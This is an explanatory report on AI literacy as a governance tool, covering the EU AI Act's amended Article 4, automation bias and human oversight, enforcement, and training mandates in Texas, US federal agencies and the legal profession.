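# AI Literacy Requirements and Credentials as a Governance Instrument

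## What is AI literacy, and how is it supposed to make AI safer?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to use artificial intelligence, judge its output and understand its risks. The idea comes from education research, but governments now use it to govern AI. The European Union obliges organisations to build AI literacy among their staff, China requires AI lessons in schools, and the British government backs digital badges for people who finish short courses. These policies share the expectation that people who understand AI will catch more of its mistakes and do less damage with it. That is plausible, but attendance at lessons doesn't show that people's behaviour has changed.

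### Two definitions

Researchers often start from the definition in *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which reviewed 150 documents, ranging from university syllabuses to opinion polls. Long and Magerko described AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool in private life and at work. They left out programming, arguing that most people who encounter AI in daily life will never need to program it and that a coding requirement would put many learners off.

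Their list has seventeen competencies, grouped under five questions:

- *What is AI?* (four competencies, such as recognising whether a product uses AI at all)
- *What can AI do?* (two: knowing its strengths and weaknesses, and imagining future uses)
- *How does AI work?* (nine, from the steps of machine learning to the way training examples shape a result)
- *How should AI be used?* (one, on ethics)
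- *How do people perceive AI?* (one: that people program these systems)

More than half of the seventeen competencies are about how AI works. The one closest to safety is knowing what AI does well and badly, and therefore when to use it. None covers finding the mistake in a particular output. Some of the content is also out of date. Long and Magerko wrote in 2020 that humans were still better at most tasks requiring creativity or the transfer of knowledge, and a course that still taught this would mislead people. They said at the time that the list would need to grow with the technology.

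Article 3(56) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and affected persons to "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. Providers develop an AI system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers use a system in a professional capacity. Affected persons include, for example, loan applicants whose requests an AI system scores.

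Long and Magerko describe a general competence that people use both at home and at work. The Act ties literacy to a role, because what someone needs to know depends on their rights and obligations under the law. Someone who uses a chatbot as a hobby, for example, is not a deployer. The Act also lists no competencies and sets no level. Long and Magerko want people to be able to evaluate AI, but half of the legal definition requires only awareness. A person can be aware that AI summaries contain errors and still be unable to find one. Recital 20, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is more concrete. It mentions suitable ways of interpreting a system's output and, for affected persons, understanding how AI-assisted decisions will affect them.

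The definition of AI literacy includes affected persons, but the employer's duty in Article 4, which the EU rewrote in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, covers only staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf. Employers must consider the loan applicant when they plan the training, though they don't have to train the applicant.

### Four instruments, and who pays for them

A duty on employers makes them pay for AI literacy training through course fees and working hours. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the organisation whose complaints or job applications its AI systems process. The usual economic argument for compulsion is that a firm that pays for training but gets only part of the benefit will tend to buy too little of it. However, when the EU softened Article 4, it cited data showing extra compliance costs, particularly for smaller enterprises.

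A **credential** is any document offered as evidence of a person's competence, from a certificate of attendance to an examined professional qualification. It belongs to the individual, who can take it to another job. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) describes the British version. Industry develops short courses, a government hub offers them free, and people who spend the time to finish earn a badge meant to show any employer that they are competent. Google, Microsoft and IBM are partners in the wider training programme, so companies that sell AI help teach people about it. The badge directly benefits job-seekers and employers who can't test every applicant themselves. It benefits the public only if it reflects real competence.

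Taxpayers fund a **school curriculum**, and each hour spent on AI takes time from other lessons. The curriculum is meant to benefit pupils, perhaps years later. It can reach many of them. Velasco and colleagues put enrolment in Beijing's compulsory AI courses at about 1.8 million pupils.

**Voluntary public courses** are the least demanding instrument. More than a million people worldwide have completed Finland's *Elements of AI*, which has been free since 2018. The sponsor pays for the course, and learners take it in their own time. The likely weakness is self-selection, since the people who sign up may be the curious and careful ones, who need the course least.

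### From a rule to fewer harms

All of these instruments rely on a rule (or, for a voluntary course, an offer) leading to training, training leading to learning, learning changing behaviour, and changed behaviour reducing harm. Each of these links needs its own kind of evidence.

**Rule to training.** Attendance records are evidence for this step. They show that training took place, but not that employees paid attention or that the rule caused the training. Velasco and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 77% of firms planned to reskill or upskill staff to work alongside AI, and many of those firms would presumably have run courses without any law.

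Evidence that training leads to learning comes from a test before and after the course, preferably with a comparison group that has not taken it and a repeat test some months later. The test has to measure what people can do, because a questionnaire about how literate they feel may only measure confidence. It also has to cover the right subject. Velasco and colleagues point out that corporate training mostly aims at productivity. Staff can become fluent at prompting and still not recognise when a model's output is misleading.

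The best evidence on whether learning about AI changes behaviour comes from watching people at work, under ordinary deadlines, when they don't know which outputs contain an error. Surveys offer weaker evidence. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 students at an American public university about their use of language models for academic writing. About a third were "Strategic" users, who deliberately limited and checked what the AI contributed, while 4.5% were "Dependent" users, who let it do much of the thinking. AI literacy predicted the type of reliance, but the amount was associated with students' beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI.

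If that pattern holds more widely, a good course might change how people rely on AI without making them use it less, which is roughly what its advocates hope for. But the students reported their own habits, and a correlation can't show that teaching would move anyone from one type to another. The outcome measures in Hossain's survey may also penalize careful restraint. The Strategic users scored lowest on them, apparently because the questions were about what students had achieved *with AI*.

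**Behaviour to harm.** Establishing that changed behaviour reduces harm requires comparing wrong decisions, complaints or incidents in trained and untrained organisations. This is difficult because many harms go unrecorded and people sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe a recruitment tool whose maker promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the best-performing group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The ratio is 75%, so the tool has missed its target, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who lets the result pass may have been careless or sensible, and until that is settled, nobody can say whether training would have prevented a mistake.

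Losses also compound along the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of employees attend a course, half of those learn to check output properly, and half of those still do it when busy. Despite 90% attendance, only about 22% of staff work differently. Velasco and colleagues conclude that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme, public or corporate, doing what Article 4 calls for. This doesn't mean the programmes fail, because there is so little validated measurement that even an effective programme's results would be hard to demonstrate.

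### What the trained person has to do

The behaviour that matters most for safety is human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can notice its errors and override it. The AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes the law lists as dangerous to safety or rights, such as hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 14, providers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and disregard their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

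The same problem arises in less dramatic work. A clerk at an electricity company might use AI summaries to handle customers' letters. One letter gives a meter reading of 4,100, but the summary says 4,700, and the clerk bills for 4,700 even though the letter is open in the next window. Researchers call acting on a wrong output an error of commission. Another letter mentions that the customer depends on a dialysis machine at home. The summary leaves this out, so the clerk sees nothing unusual and lets a routine disconnection go ahead. This is an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

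The clerk needs different habits to catch the two errors. A wrong meter reading is visible, and the clerk can check it in seconds. The clerk will find the omitted dialysis machine only by reading the letter, which is the work the company bought the tool to save. So a lesson that "AI makes mistakes" probably helps more with errors of commission than with errors of omission, where the clerk needs time as well as knowledge.

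AI literacy aims at appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a clerk uses AI summaries of a hundred letters, and ten of the summaries are flawed. If the clerk accepts every summary, ninety letters are handled correctly and no errors are caught. Rereading every letter may catch all ten errors, but then the tool saves no time. A course that only made people suspicious would push them towards rereading everything, and it would look successful on a test that counted only caught errors. Measuring appropriate reliance therefore takes two rates: the share of sound outputs people follow and the share of flawed ones they reject.

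Laux and Ruschemeier treat overcorrection as a serious danger. Systematically discounting AI output is also a bias, and it affects both the organisation and the people whose cases the organisation decides. With letters, it mostly wastes time. When the AI is judging something the reviewer can't simply look up, overruling a correct answer can itself do harm.

They also list many causes that psychologists have proposed for automation bias, including training, tiredness, conscientiousness, accountability for the outcome, interface design, workload, task complexity and the social setting. Training is only one of these. Psychologists understand the bias mainly as a problem of attention, and an inattentive person may not lack knowledge. Our clerk may know that summaries can be wrong and still skim the fortieth one of the day.

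### The case for literacy, and the first objection

AI literacy is cheap compared with redesigning or independently testing a system. In its guidance *AI literacy*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells organisations that the law does not require an external certificate, a standardised course or a dedicated AI officer, and points them to free courses.

The stronger argument for the literacy duty is that it covers more uses of AI than the Act's oversight rules do. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would count as high-risk, and the oversight rules apply only to those. The literacy duty applies whatever the organisation's sector or size, and the Bundesnetzagentur confirms that it covers general-purpose chatbots. No inspector will ever look at each letter, email and spreadsheet that passes through such tools, but the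 user is there every time.

Other rules also depend on AI literacy. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which they can do only if such people are available. Instructions for use are little help to people who can't follow them.

The first objection is that AI literacy requirements move responsibility from the makers of AI to its users. The software company decides how confident a summary looks and whether each statement links to the line of the letter it came from. If every failure leads only to another course for the clerk, that design never changes. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the Act's criteria for classing a system as high-risk do not include a design likely to induce automation bias. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their awareness duty as a mere notification requirement.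 A notice is easy to issue, and after an accident everyone can say that the clerk had been warned.

A fair reply is that the software company can't set the clerk's workload, and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that deployers should share the duty to make overseers aware of the bias. For high-risk systems, the Act also puts obligations on both makers and deployers, so training the user doesn't replace the maker's duties. The objection is stronger for ordinary tools outside the high-risk category, where the argument from reach is most persuasive. An electricity company that buys a plain summarising tool has to support its clerk's AI literacy, but Article 14 does not oblige the seller to make the summaries easy to check.

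## What does EU law require of organisations that supply or use AI?

The electricity company's duty towards its clerk comes from Article 4 of the AI Act. The first version of that article applied from 2 February 2025. A second version replaced it on 27 July 2026, after the EU's institutions had disagreed for eight months about whether organisations should have a literacy duty at all. The Act also has stricter rules on the people who oversee high-risk systems, but they don't apply before December 2027.

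Article 4 also applies to organisations outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU, so it probably covers a Toronto translation agency that runs a French client's documents through a chatbot. The Act does not cover military systems or systems built solely for scientific research.

### The two versions of Article 4

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording on the same page.

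| Element | Until 26 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | "take measures to ensure" literacy | "take measures to support the development of" literacy |
| How hard they must try | "to their best extent" | No wording on effort |
| Level to reach | "a sufficient level" | None, and no duty to guarantee "any specific level" for any individual |
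| Whose literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same people |
| What to take into account | People's knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people on whom the organisation uses the AI | The same factors |
| Duties of public bodies | None | The Commission and national governments must help, and a board of national representatives must adopt recommendations |

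The important deletion is "a sufficient level". Suppose the electricity company gives forty clerks an hour's course on AI summaries, and a check a month later finds that fifteen still approve summaries without opening the letter. Under the old text, a regulator could have argued that these clerks lacked a sufficient level of literacy, and asked what else the company might have done. The company would have replied that it had tried its best. The new text sets no level for the clerks to reach, so the regulator would have to criticise the course itself.

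The phrase "to their best extent" meant that the old duty did not require results, so an organisation that tried hard and failed was protected. But the phrase also set a demanding standard. A large bank that bought the cheapest video it could find would have struggled to show that this was its best. The new text has no equivalent phrase, so on a literal reading any measure that supports literacy is enough, however small.

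That reading probably goes too far. Organisations must still take account of what their people know, where they use the AI and whom it affects. If an organisation shows a general video about the history of AI to loan officers who use a scoring tool, it takes account of none of these things, and a regulator could call that a breach without testing anyone. The law therefore limits which measures an organisation can choose, though it gives little guidance on how ambitious they should be.

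The sentence about individuals changes less than it seems to, because organisations only had to do their best before and never had to guarantee any particular employee's competence. The German learning platform AI Campus, in *EU AI Act* (2026), presents the sentence as the new element and welcomes the amendment as pragmatic. The sentence reassures organisations more than it reduces their obligations, and a regulator can still ask whether their measures help the workforce as a whole.

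Very little has changed for organisations that took the old duty seriously, but regulators will now find it much harder to prove a breach.

### How the duty survived

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, wanted to go further and let organisations choose whether to train people. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission's proposal would have replaced the mandatory duty in Article 4 with encouragement from the Commission and national governments. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026) dates the proposal to 19 November 2025.

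The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both agree to any such change. Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to keep a duty on organisations but soften it, according to *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy*, a page by the compliance vendor Annexa. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 followed on 8 July.

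The legislators gave their reasons in recital 8 of the new regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). Stakeholders had told them that a strict obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every type of provider and deployer. The obligation also added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The legislators added that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible sanctions.

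Neither reason is about whether the duty worked. The recital contains no figure for the burden and no evidence of what employees had learned. It also makes the old duty sound harsher than it was, because the legislators left out the words "to their best extent". If small enterprises were the problem, the legislators could have lightened the duty for them alone, but they also lowered the standard for the largest banks and AI developers.

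The better defence of the amendment is legal certainty. Nobody had defined "sufficient", so a cautious small firm might have bought more training and kept more paperwork than it needed. This argument is reasonable for a firm of ten people but much weaker for a company with its own legal department.

### What public bodies now have to do

The new Article 4 requires the Commission and the Member States to support organisations' efforts, especially those of small and medium-sized enterprises. Recital 8 mentions training opportunities, information and the exchange of good practice. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the Member States, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The Board must take account of European competence frameworks, such as the EU's general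 framework for citizens' digital skills.

The examples and recommendations matter because, now that the phrase "a sufficient level" has been removed, they are the closest thing to a standard that an organisation or regulator could consult. But Article 4 sets no deadline for them.

The Board has met at least twice since the amendment. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the 17 September meeting covered enforcement, the next steps in applying the Act and a cybersecurity plan. On 18 November, governments told each other about their literacy work, among other things. The European Commission's account of that meeting, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), mentions no literacy recommendations. The Commission expects the next meeting to be in early March.

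The Commission's examples must appear on the Single Information Platform, which it opened in October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, 2025). The Commission also has an older repository of more than forty literacy practices, but it warns that copying them does not create a presumption of compliance (European Commission, *AI talent, skills and literacy*). If the new examples come with the same warning, a small firm will still have to judge for itself whether it has done enough to comply.

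The day after the Board's November meeting, the Council of the EU published *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026), about conclusions that call for people at all stages of life to have the skills to engage critically with AI. Council conclusions express political priorities and give employers no new duties.

### The Commission's reading of the duty

The fullest official explanation of Article 4 is still a document from before the amendment, the European Commission's *AI Literacy - Questions & Answers* (2025). The National Law Review dates it to 7 May 2025. The Commission's AI Office, the department responsible for the Act, wrote that as a minimum an organisation should:

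1. make sure its people have a general understanding of AI, including which AI the organisation uses and what the opportunities and dangers are;
2. consider whether it is a provider or a deployer;
3. consider the risks of its systems and what employees need to know about them;
4. build its literacy measures on that analysis, allowing for differences in people's knowledge and for the sector and purpose of use.

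The four points are a planning exercise, and an organisation can work through them all without finding out whether anyone learned anything. The AI Office confirmed that Article 4 does not require organisations to measure employees' knowledge. Article 4 does not require a certificate either, and an internal record of training or other guidance is enough.

The AI Office says that asking staff to read a system's instructions for use may be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. Employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts need to know about its specific risks, such as hallucination (false statements that sound right). The duty also covers contractors. The AI Office would normally treat people with a degree in AI development as literate, but even they may need to learn about the organisation's own systems or the law.

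The advice on measurement fitted the old text badly, because an employer can't know whether its staff have reached a sufficient level without finding out what they know. The AI Office treated the level as something to aim for, and nobody had to show that they had reached it. Much of the softening had therefore already happened in May 2025, fourteen months before the amendment. But the AI Office's answers don't bind national regulators or courts, which might have taken "a sufficient level" more literally if the amendment hadn't ruled that out.

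National guidance can also be more demanding than the Commission's. In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published a four-step plan (identify, set objectives, implement, evaluate), which SAIG lists in its timeline of AI rules. An organisation that follows the plan must check whether its measures worked, which the Commission left optional.

No version of the questions and answers that reflects the new wording has been found. The four considerations should still be useful because they rest on factors that appear in both versions of Article 4. However, the answers about a "sufficient level" are out of date, and an employer who relies on them could think the law requires more than it does.

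### Enforcement and penalties

National market surveillance authorities, which check products against EU rules, enforce Article 4; the AI Office does not. Supervision began on 2 August 2026, six days after the new wording took effect. The earlier, stricter wording was law for almost eighteen months, but the rules for supervising it did not apply while it was in force.

It is unclear whether an authority could still penalise an organisation for doing nothing in 2025. When asked almost the same question, the AI Office replied that the Act's prohibitions already applied and that cooperation among authorities would ensure coherence, which does not answer it.

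Many governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for telling the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance. Only eight Member States had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Article 99 of the Act sets maximum fines for particular breaches, each as a sum of money and a share of turnover. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. Slightly larger firms, which the Act calls small mid-caps, also get the lower figure, except for prohibited practices. The maximums are:

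- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices;
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of a list of other duties, including deployers' duties for high-risk systems;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Article 4 is on none of these lists, but some commercial advice gets this wrong. Annexa, for instance, puts literacy breaches under Article 99(4), which doesn't cover Article 4, and misstates that provision's maximum fines as €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover.

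An employer that trains nobody faces no fine set at EU level, but it risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover if it answers an authority's request with a false attendance list.

A breach of Article 4 can still have consequences, because Article 99(1) requires Member States to lay down penalties or other measures for any infringement of the Act. These can include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, so the penalty for the same breach can differ between countries. Member States were due to adopt their rules by 2 August 2025, but according to SAIG, the Netherlands did not open a public consultation on the bill setting out its sanctions until 20 April 2026.

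Any sanction must be proportionate. The AI Office expects sanctions to be more likely where there is proof that an incident happened because people lacked training or guidance. A company that can show serious training may also receive a lower fine for some other breach, because an authority setting a fine under Article 99 must consider the organisation's technical and organisational measures.

No enforcement action under Article 4 has become public so far. The Commission, which has its own powers over the makers of general-purpose models, has focused on larger companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

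### Claims for damages

People who suffer harm can also sue, but they have to rely on national law because the AI Act gives them no right to compensation. For example, to build a claim on Article 4, the electricity customer whose dialysis machine the AI summary left out would typically have to show that the company failed to support its clerk's AI literacy and that this failure caused the disconnection. The company could reply that a well-trained clerk in a hurry would have missed the machine too. Since July 2026 it can also point to almost any suitable course as proof that it met its duty. An ordinary negligence claim might be easier, because the customer could argue that the company should have read the letter, whatever its clerk knew about AI.

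Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to enforce the AI Act through collective actions, because Article 110 adds it to the list of laws enforceable this way. It is unclear whether a court would accept that a failure to train staff harms consumers collectively.

### Stricter duties for high-risk systems

Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employer that assigns oversight to an incompetent person breaches this rule no matter how many courses it has offered, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

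Article 26(2) lists competence and training separately, so a certificate of attendance shouldn't be enough to show that someone is competent. A course also can't give people authority, so someone who understands that a score is wrong may still have no power to do anything about it.

Article 14 in turn requires providers to make effective oversight possible. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The more a provider relies on measures carried out by the deployer, the more the competence of the deployer's staff matters. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

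The amending regulation postponed both articles from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained in recital 2 that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance harder than expected.

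Because Article 4's literacy duty has been softened and Article 26(2) postponed, neither requires a minimum level of competence before December 2027 from someone who uses an AI score to decide on a loan or job application. Other laws still apply, such as the EU's data protection rules on fully automated decisions, but they do not address the reviewer's understanding of AI.

### A small agency with a chatbot

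For example, an advertising agency might have eight employees and two regular freelancers who draft and translate copy with a general-purpose chatbot. The agency is a deployer, and this use isn't high-risk, so Article 4 is the only one of these duties that applies to it.

A morning's work could be enough. The owner lists the AI tools people use, including those they signed up for themselves, and asks what could go wrong with each. The chatbot might invent a clinical trial for a face cream or mistranslate an allergy warning. An employee might paste a client's unpublished plans into it. The owner then spends an hour going through these examples with everyone, including freelancers, and they agree to check every factual claim against the client's documents. The owner keeps a dated note of the session as the record.

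If an employee lets an invented claim into an advertisement a week later, the agency may have broken advertising law, but that mistake alone doesn't put it in breach of Article 4. If the owner had done nothing, the agency would be in breach, and the penalty would depend on the country. Member States must take small firms' interests and economic viability into account when they impose penalties.

A freelancer who works alone is also a deployer, but has no staff to train.

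If the agency commissions its own chatbot and puts it online under its own name, the agency becomes a provider. Choosing an open-source system would not usually help it avoid the Act, because the exemption for such systems doesn't extend to those under the transparency rules of Article 50, which cover text generators.

### A bank that scores loan applicants

A bank that buys a tool to score loan applicants is also a deployer, but the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring among high-risk uses. For now, the bank has the same literacy duty as the agency, but it must do more to meet that duty because it has to consider the context in which it uses the tool and the applicants it scores. Its loan officers should at least know what information the score is based on and for which applicants it is likely to be unreliable.

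Suppose an applicant moved to the country a year ago. The tool gives the applicant a score of 540, below the bank's cut-off of 600, mainly because their local credit history is short. The file also contains proof of eight years' steady salary abroad. Today the bank can meet Article 4 by training its loan officer sensibly, even if its procedures forbid the officer from overruling the score.

From 2 December 2027, that would no longer be enough. The person who oversees the tool must have the competence to recognise that the score has very little basis and the authority to override it. A bank that requires two extra signatures for each override and counts overrides against the officer's targets would have trouble showing that the officer has this authority. If its worldwide turnover were €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million.

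The tool's supplier would have to design it so that the officer can interpret the score and disregard it. If the bank developed the tool itself and uses it under its own name, it has the duties of both provider and deployer, and is itself responsible if the screen shows a score without reasons.

However, the bank may be able to avoid the stricter rules. Under Article 111(2), they apply to a system in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. That gives the bank a reason to install its tool early and change it as little as possible. Lenders do update their scoring models, and it isn't obvious whether retraining one on newer data would count as a significant design change. Read literally, Article 111(2) even exempts these older systems from everything in the Act except its prohibitions, and so from Article 4. It would be surprising if the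 legislators had meant that, given that the AI Office suggests extra literacy measures for high-risk systems. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

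## Who else requires or promotes AI training for adults?

Article 4 leaves the choice of training to the employer. Texas approves the courses and requires public employees to take one every year, and a county that doesn't comply can lose grant money. Most other rules for adults are looser. American lawyers must be competent with the AI tools they use but rarely have to take a course on them, and the national programmes in Britain, Singapore and Finland are voluntary.

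### Public employees in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3512*, in force since 1 September 2025, added AI to the cybersecurity training that the state already required of public employees. The rules depend on the employer:

- In state agencies, everyone who uses a computer for at least 25% of their required duties must take a course each year. So must every elected or appointed officer, however little they use one.
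- In local governments, the same threshold applies to employees and officials alike, provided they have access to a government computer system or database.
- In school districts, only the cybersecurity coordinator has to train every year. The district decides what other employees do.

The threshold measures computer use, which is a poor guide to AI use. A records clerk who types all day but never opens a chatbot has to take the course, while a parks supervisor who spends an hour a day at a computer, all of it using a chatbot to draft safety notices, doesn't have to. According to County Progress, a magazine for Texas county officials, part-time employees who reach the 25% threshold are covered, and a county can't excuse its staff by appointing an AI officer.

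The Texas Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, certifies the courses and charges nothing for the review. By law, a course must explain how AI may be used in employees' work and teach good practice in using it. It must also be as long as the state's certified cybersecurity courses. Texas Cyber Command's *Cybersecurity Training* lists one from Sam Houston State University that takes half an hour. The AI training law doesn't require an exam.

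Certification appears to filter out some courses. By early May 2026 the department had received 87 applications, approved 57 and refused 21, or about a quarter of those it had decided, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. The department also published its own free course in April. Nobody performs this kind of check under Article 4, so employers have to judge the quality of vendors' courses themselves.

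Course material may become outdated before its approval expires, though. Certificates normally expire each 31 August, but the department extended the first year's approvals to 31 August 2027 without changing its criteria. A course approved in early 2026 can therefore run for well over a year before the state reviews it again.

Local governments must report training completion to the state by 31 August each year and arrange periodic audits. The reporting form has a field for the percentage of employees who finished. State agencies certify their compliance in their strategic plans.

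The main penalty works through grants from the criminal justice division of the governor's office. When a local government applies for a grant, it must certify that it has complied. If the division later finds that it hasn't, the local government must repay the whole grant and can't receive another for two years. The law provides no smaller penalty for a smaller lapse. A town that receives no such grants faces no comparable penalty, and the law sets no fine for state agencies or individual employees.

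All of this concerns missed training. If every employee finishes the course and one then pastes confidential case files into a public chatbot, the county has still complied with this law, though it may have broken others. In its *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025), the Texas Legislative Budget Board anticipated no significant cost to the state from the law and assumed that existing budgets could absorb it.

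### Federal employees and other public workforces

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), usually called the AI Training Act, requires the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, to provide an AI training programme for people who buy goods and services for the federal government. The office must offer the programme at least once a year and update it at least every two years. Employees don't have to attend, and agencies face no penalty if nobody does.

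The Act covers procurement staff, programme managers, engineers, testers, logistics staff, cost estimators and anyone else an agency head adds. It excludes the Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration. The Office of Management and Budget must have a way to measure participation and collect feedback, but the Act doesn't require it to assess what participants learned.

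More than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organisations registered for the autumn 2024 series, and participants gave it an average satisfaction rating of 92%, according to *Empowering responsible AI* (2024), a post by the General Services Administration (GSA), which helped run it. The rating doesn't measure how much participants learned.

It is hard to say what share of the intended workforce this reached. Timothy Cooke, whose company sells such training, found little evidence that any significant part of the acquisition workforce gets it in a Nextgov commentary, *What federal buyers need to succeed with AI-enabled procurement* (2025). The commentary overstates the gap by comparing some 12,000 registrations with about 200,000 acquisition staff. Roughly 162,000 of those work for the Department of Defense, which the Act excludes. The registrations would equal a quarter of the remaining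 48,000 civilians. The true share is probably lower, because the series was open to government employees of all kinds and not everyone who registers attends.

The Act expires in October 2032. A bill introduced in June 2025 would widen it and make the General Services Administration (GSA) responsible for it, but Congress.wiki's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (2025) records no progress since then. OPM, the federal personnel office, still offers *2026 AI Training*, a set of free modules that agencies can load into their own learning systems. However, the upcoming event on GSA's *Events and training* page in October 2026 was a hackathon for building AI agents, which won't help a contracting officer who needs the basics.

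Defense staff will receive narrower but compulsory training. Congress ordered the Defense Department to add the cybersecurity problems that AI creates to its mandatory cybersecurity training by 18 December 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515 ("Incorporation of artificial intelligence considerations into cybersecurity training")* (2025). The rule applies to members of the armed forces and civilians.

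Washington, DC has the broadest rule of these public employers. Since February 2026 it has required all city employees and contractors to take a free online course on generative AI within 90 days of being notified, according to the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *DC Becomes First Major U.S. City to Require Responsible AI Training* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention a repeat course or a penalty.

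New York State offers AI training to all state workers but requires it of agencies that choose to use the state's own AI assistant. Unlike the Texas threshold, this requirement directs training towards people who will use AI, but it doesn't cover employees who use a chatbot at work even though their agency declined the assistant.

### How a duty of competence becomes a duty to understand AI

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which nearly all US states have adopted in some form. Rule 1.1 has long required lawyers to do competent work for their clients. In 2012 the ABA added a comment to the rule telling lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and in July 2024 it applied the rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512.

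Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular AI tool they use can and can't do, but they don't have to become AI experts. How much of the tool's output they must check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who has AI summarise a large number of long contracts may not need to read every contract if they have already tested the tool's accuracy on a smaller set.

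A demand to test a sample is more useful than a demand to take a general course, because testing shows the lawyer roughly how often this tool goes wrong on this kind of document, which they need to know to decide how much to check. The electricity company could do the same with fifty of its customers' letters, but nothing in Article 4 specifically requires it to.

The ABA can't discipline anyone for ignoring the opinion. State courts and the disciplinary bodies under them enforce each state's own rules, with penalties from a reprimand to loss of the licence. Judges can also punish lawyers for what they file. Esquire Solutions' *New Jersey High Court Calls for CLE on Artificial Intelligence* describes a case in which a court punished a lawyer by ordering them to pay opposing counsel $4,000 and attend a course on AI-generated citations.

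One strength of relying on professional duties is that a certificate can't satisfy the duty of competence. The weakness is that disciplinary bodies usually hear about incompetence only when something has gone visibly wrong. A judge or opposing lawyer can look up a suspicious citation. But if a lawyer misses a bad clause in an AI-drafted contract and the contract is never disputed, nobody may ever find out that the lawyer didn't understand the tool.

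Bar associations continue to issue more detailed guidance on lawyers' use of AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, separately address competence, checking AI-assisted work, court submissions, supervision and AI systems authorised to act on their own. They interpret the state's professional rules, but the association is voluntary and doesn't license lawyers. Alabama's state bar issued a formal opinion in 2026, which Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* describes as encouraging lawyers to use AI while warning them against inflated bills. A New York City Bar committee would prefer a national framework written into the ABA's model rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

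New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted a compulsory technology credit for lawyers but did not adopt a proposed comment on technology for its competence rule, according to LawNext's *N.J. Supreme Court Adopts Tech CLE Requirement* (2025). Lawyers in the state still have a general duty of competence, but the rule lacks the explicit reference to technology that the ABA recommends.

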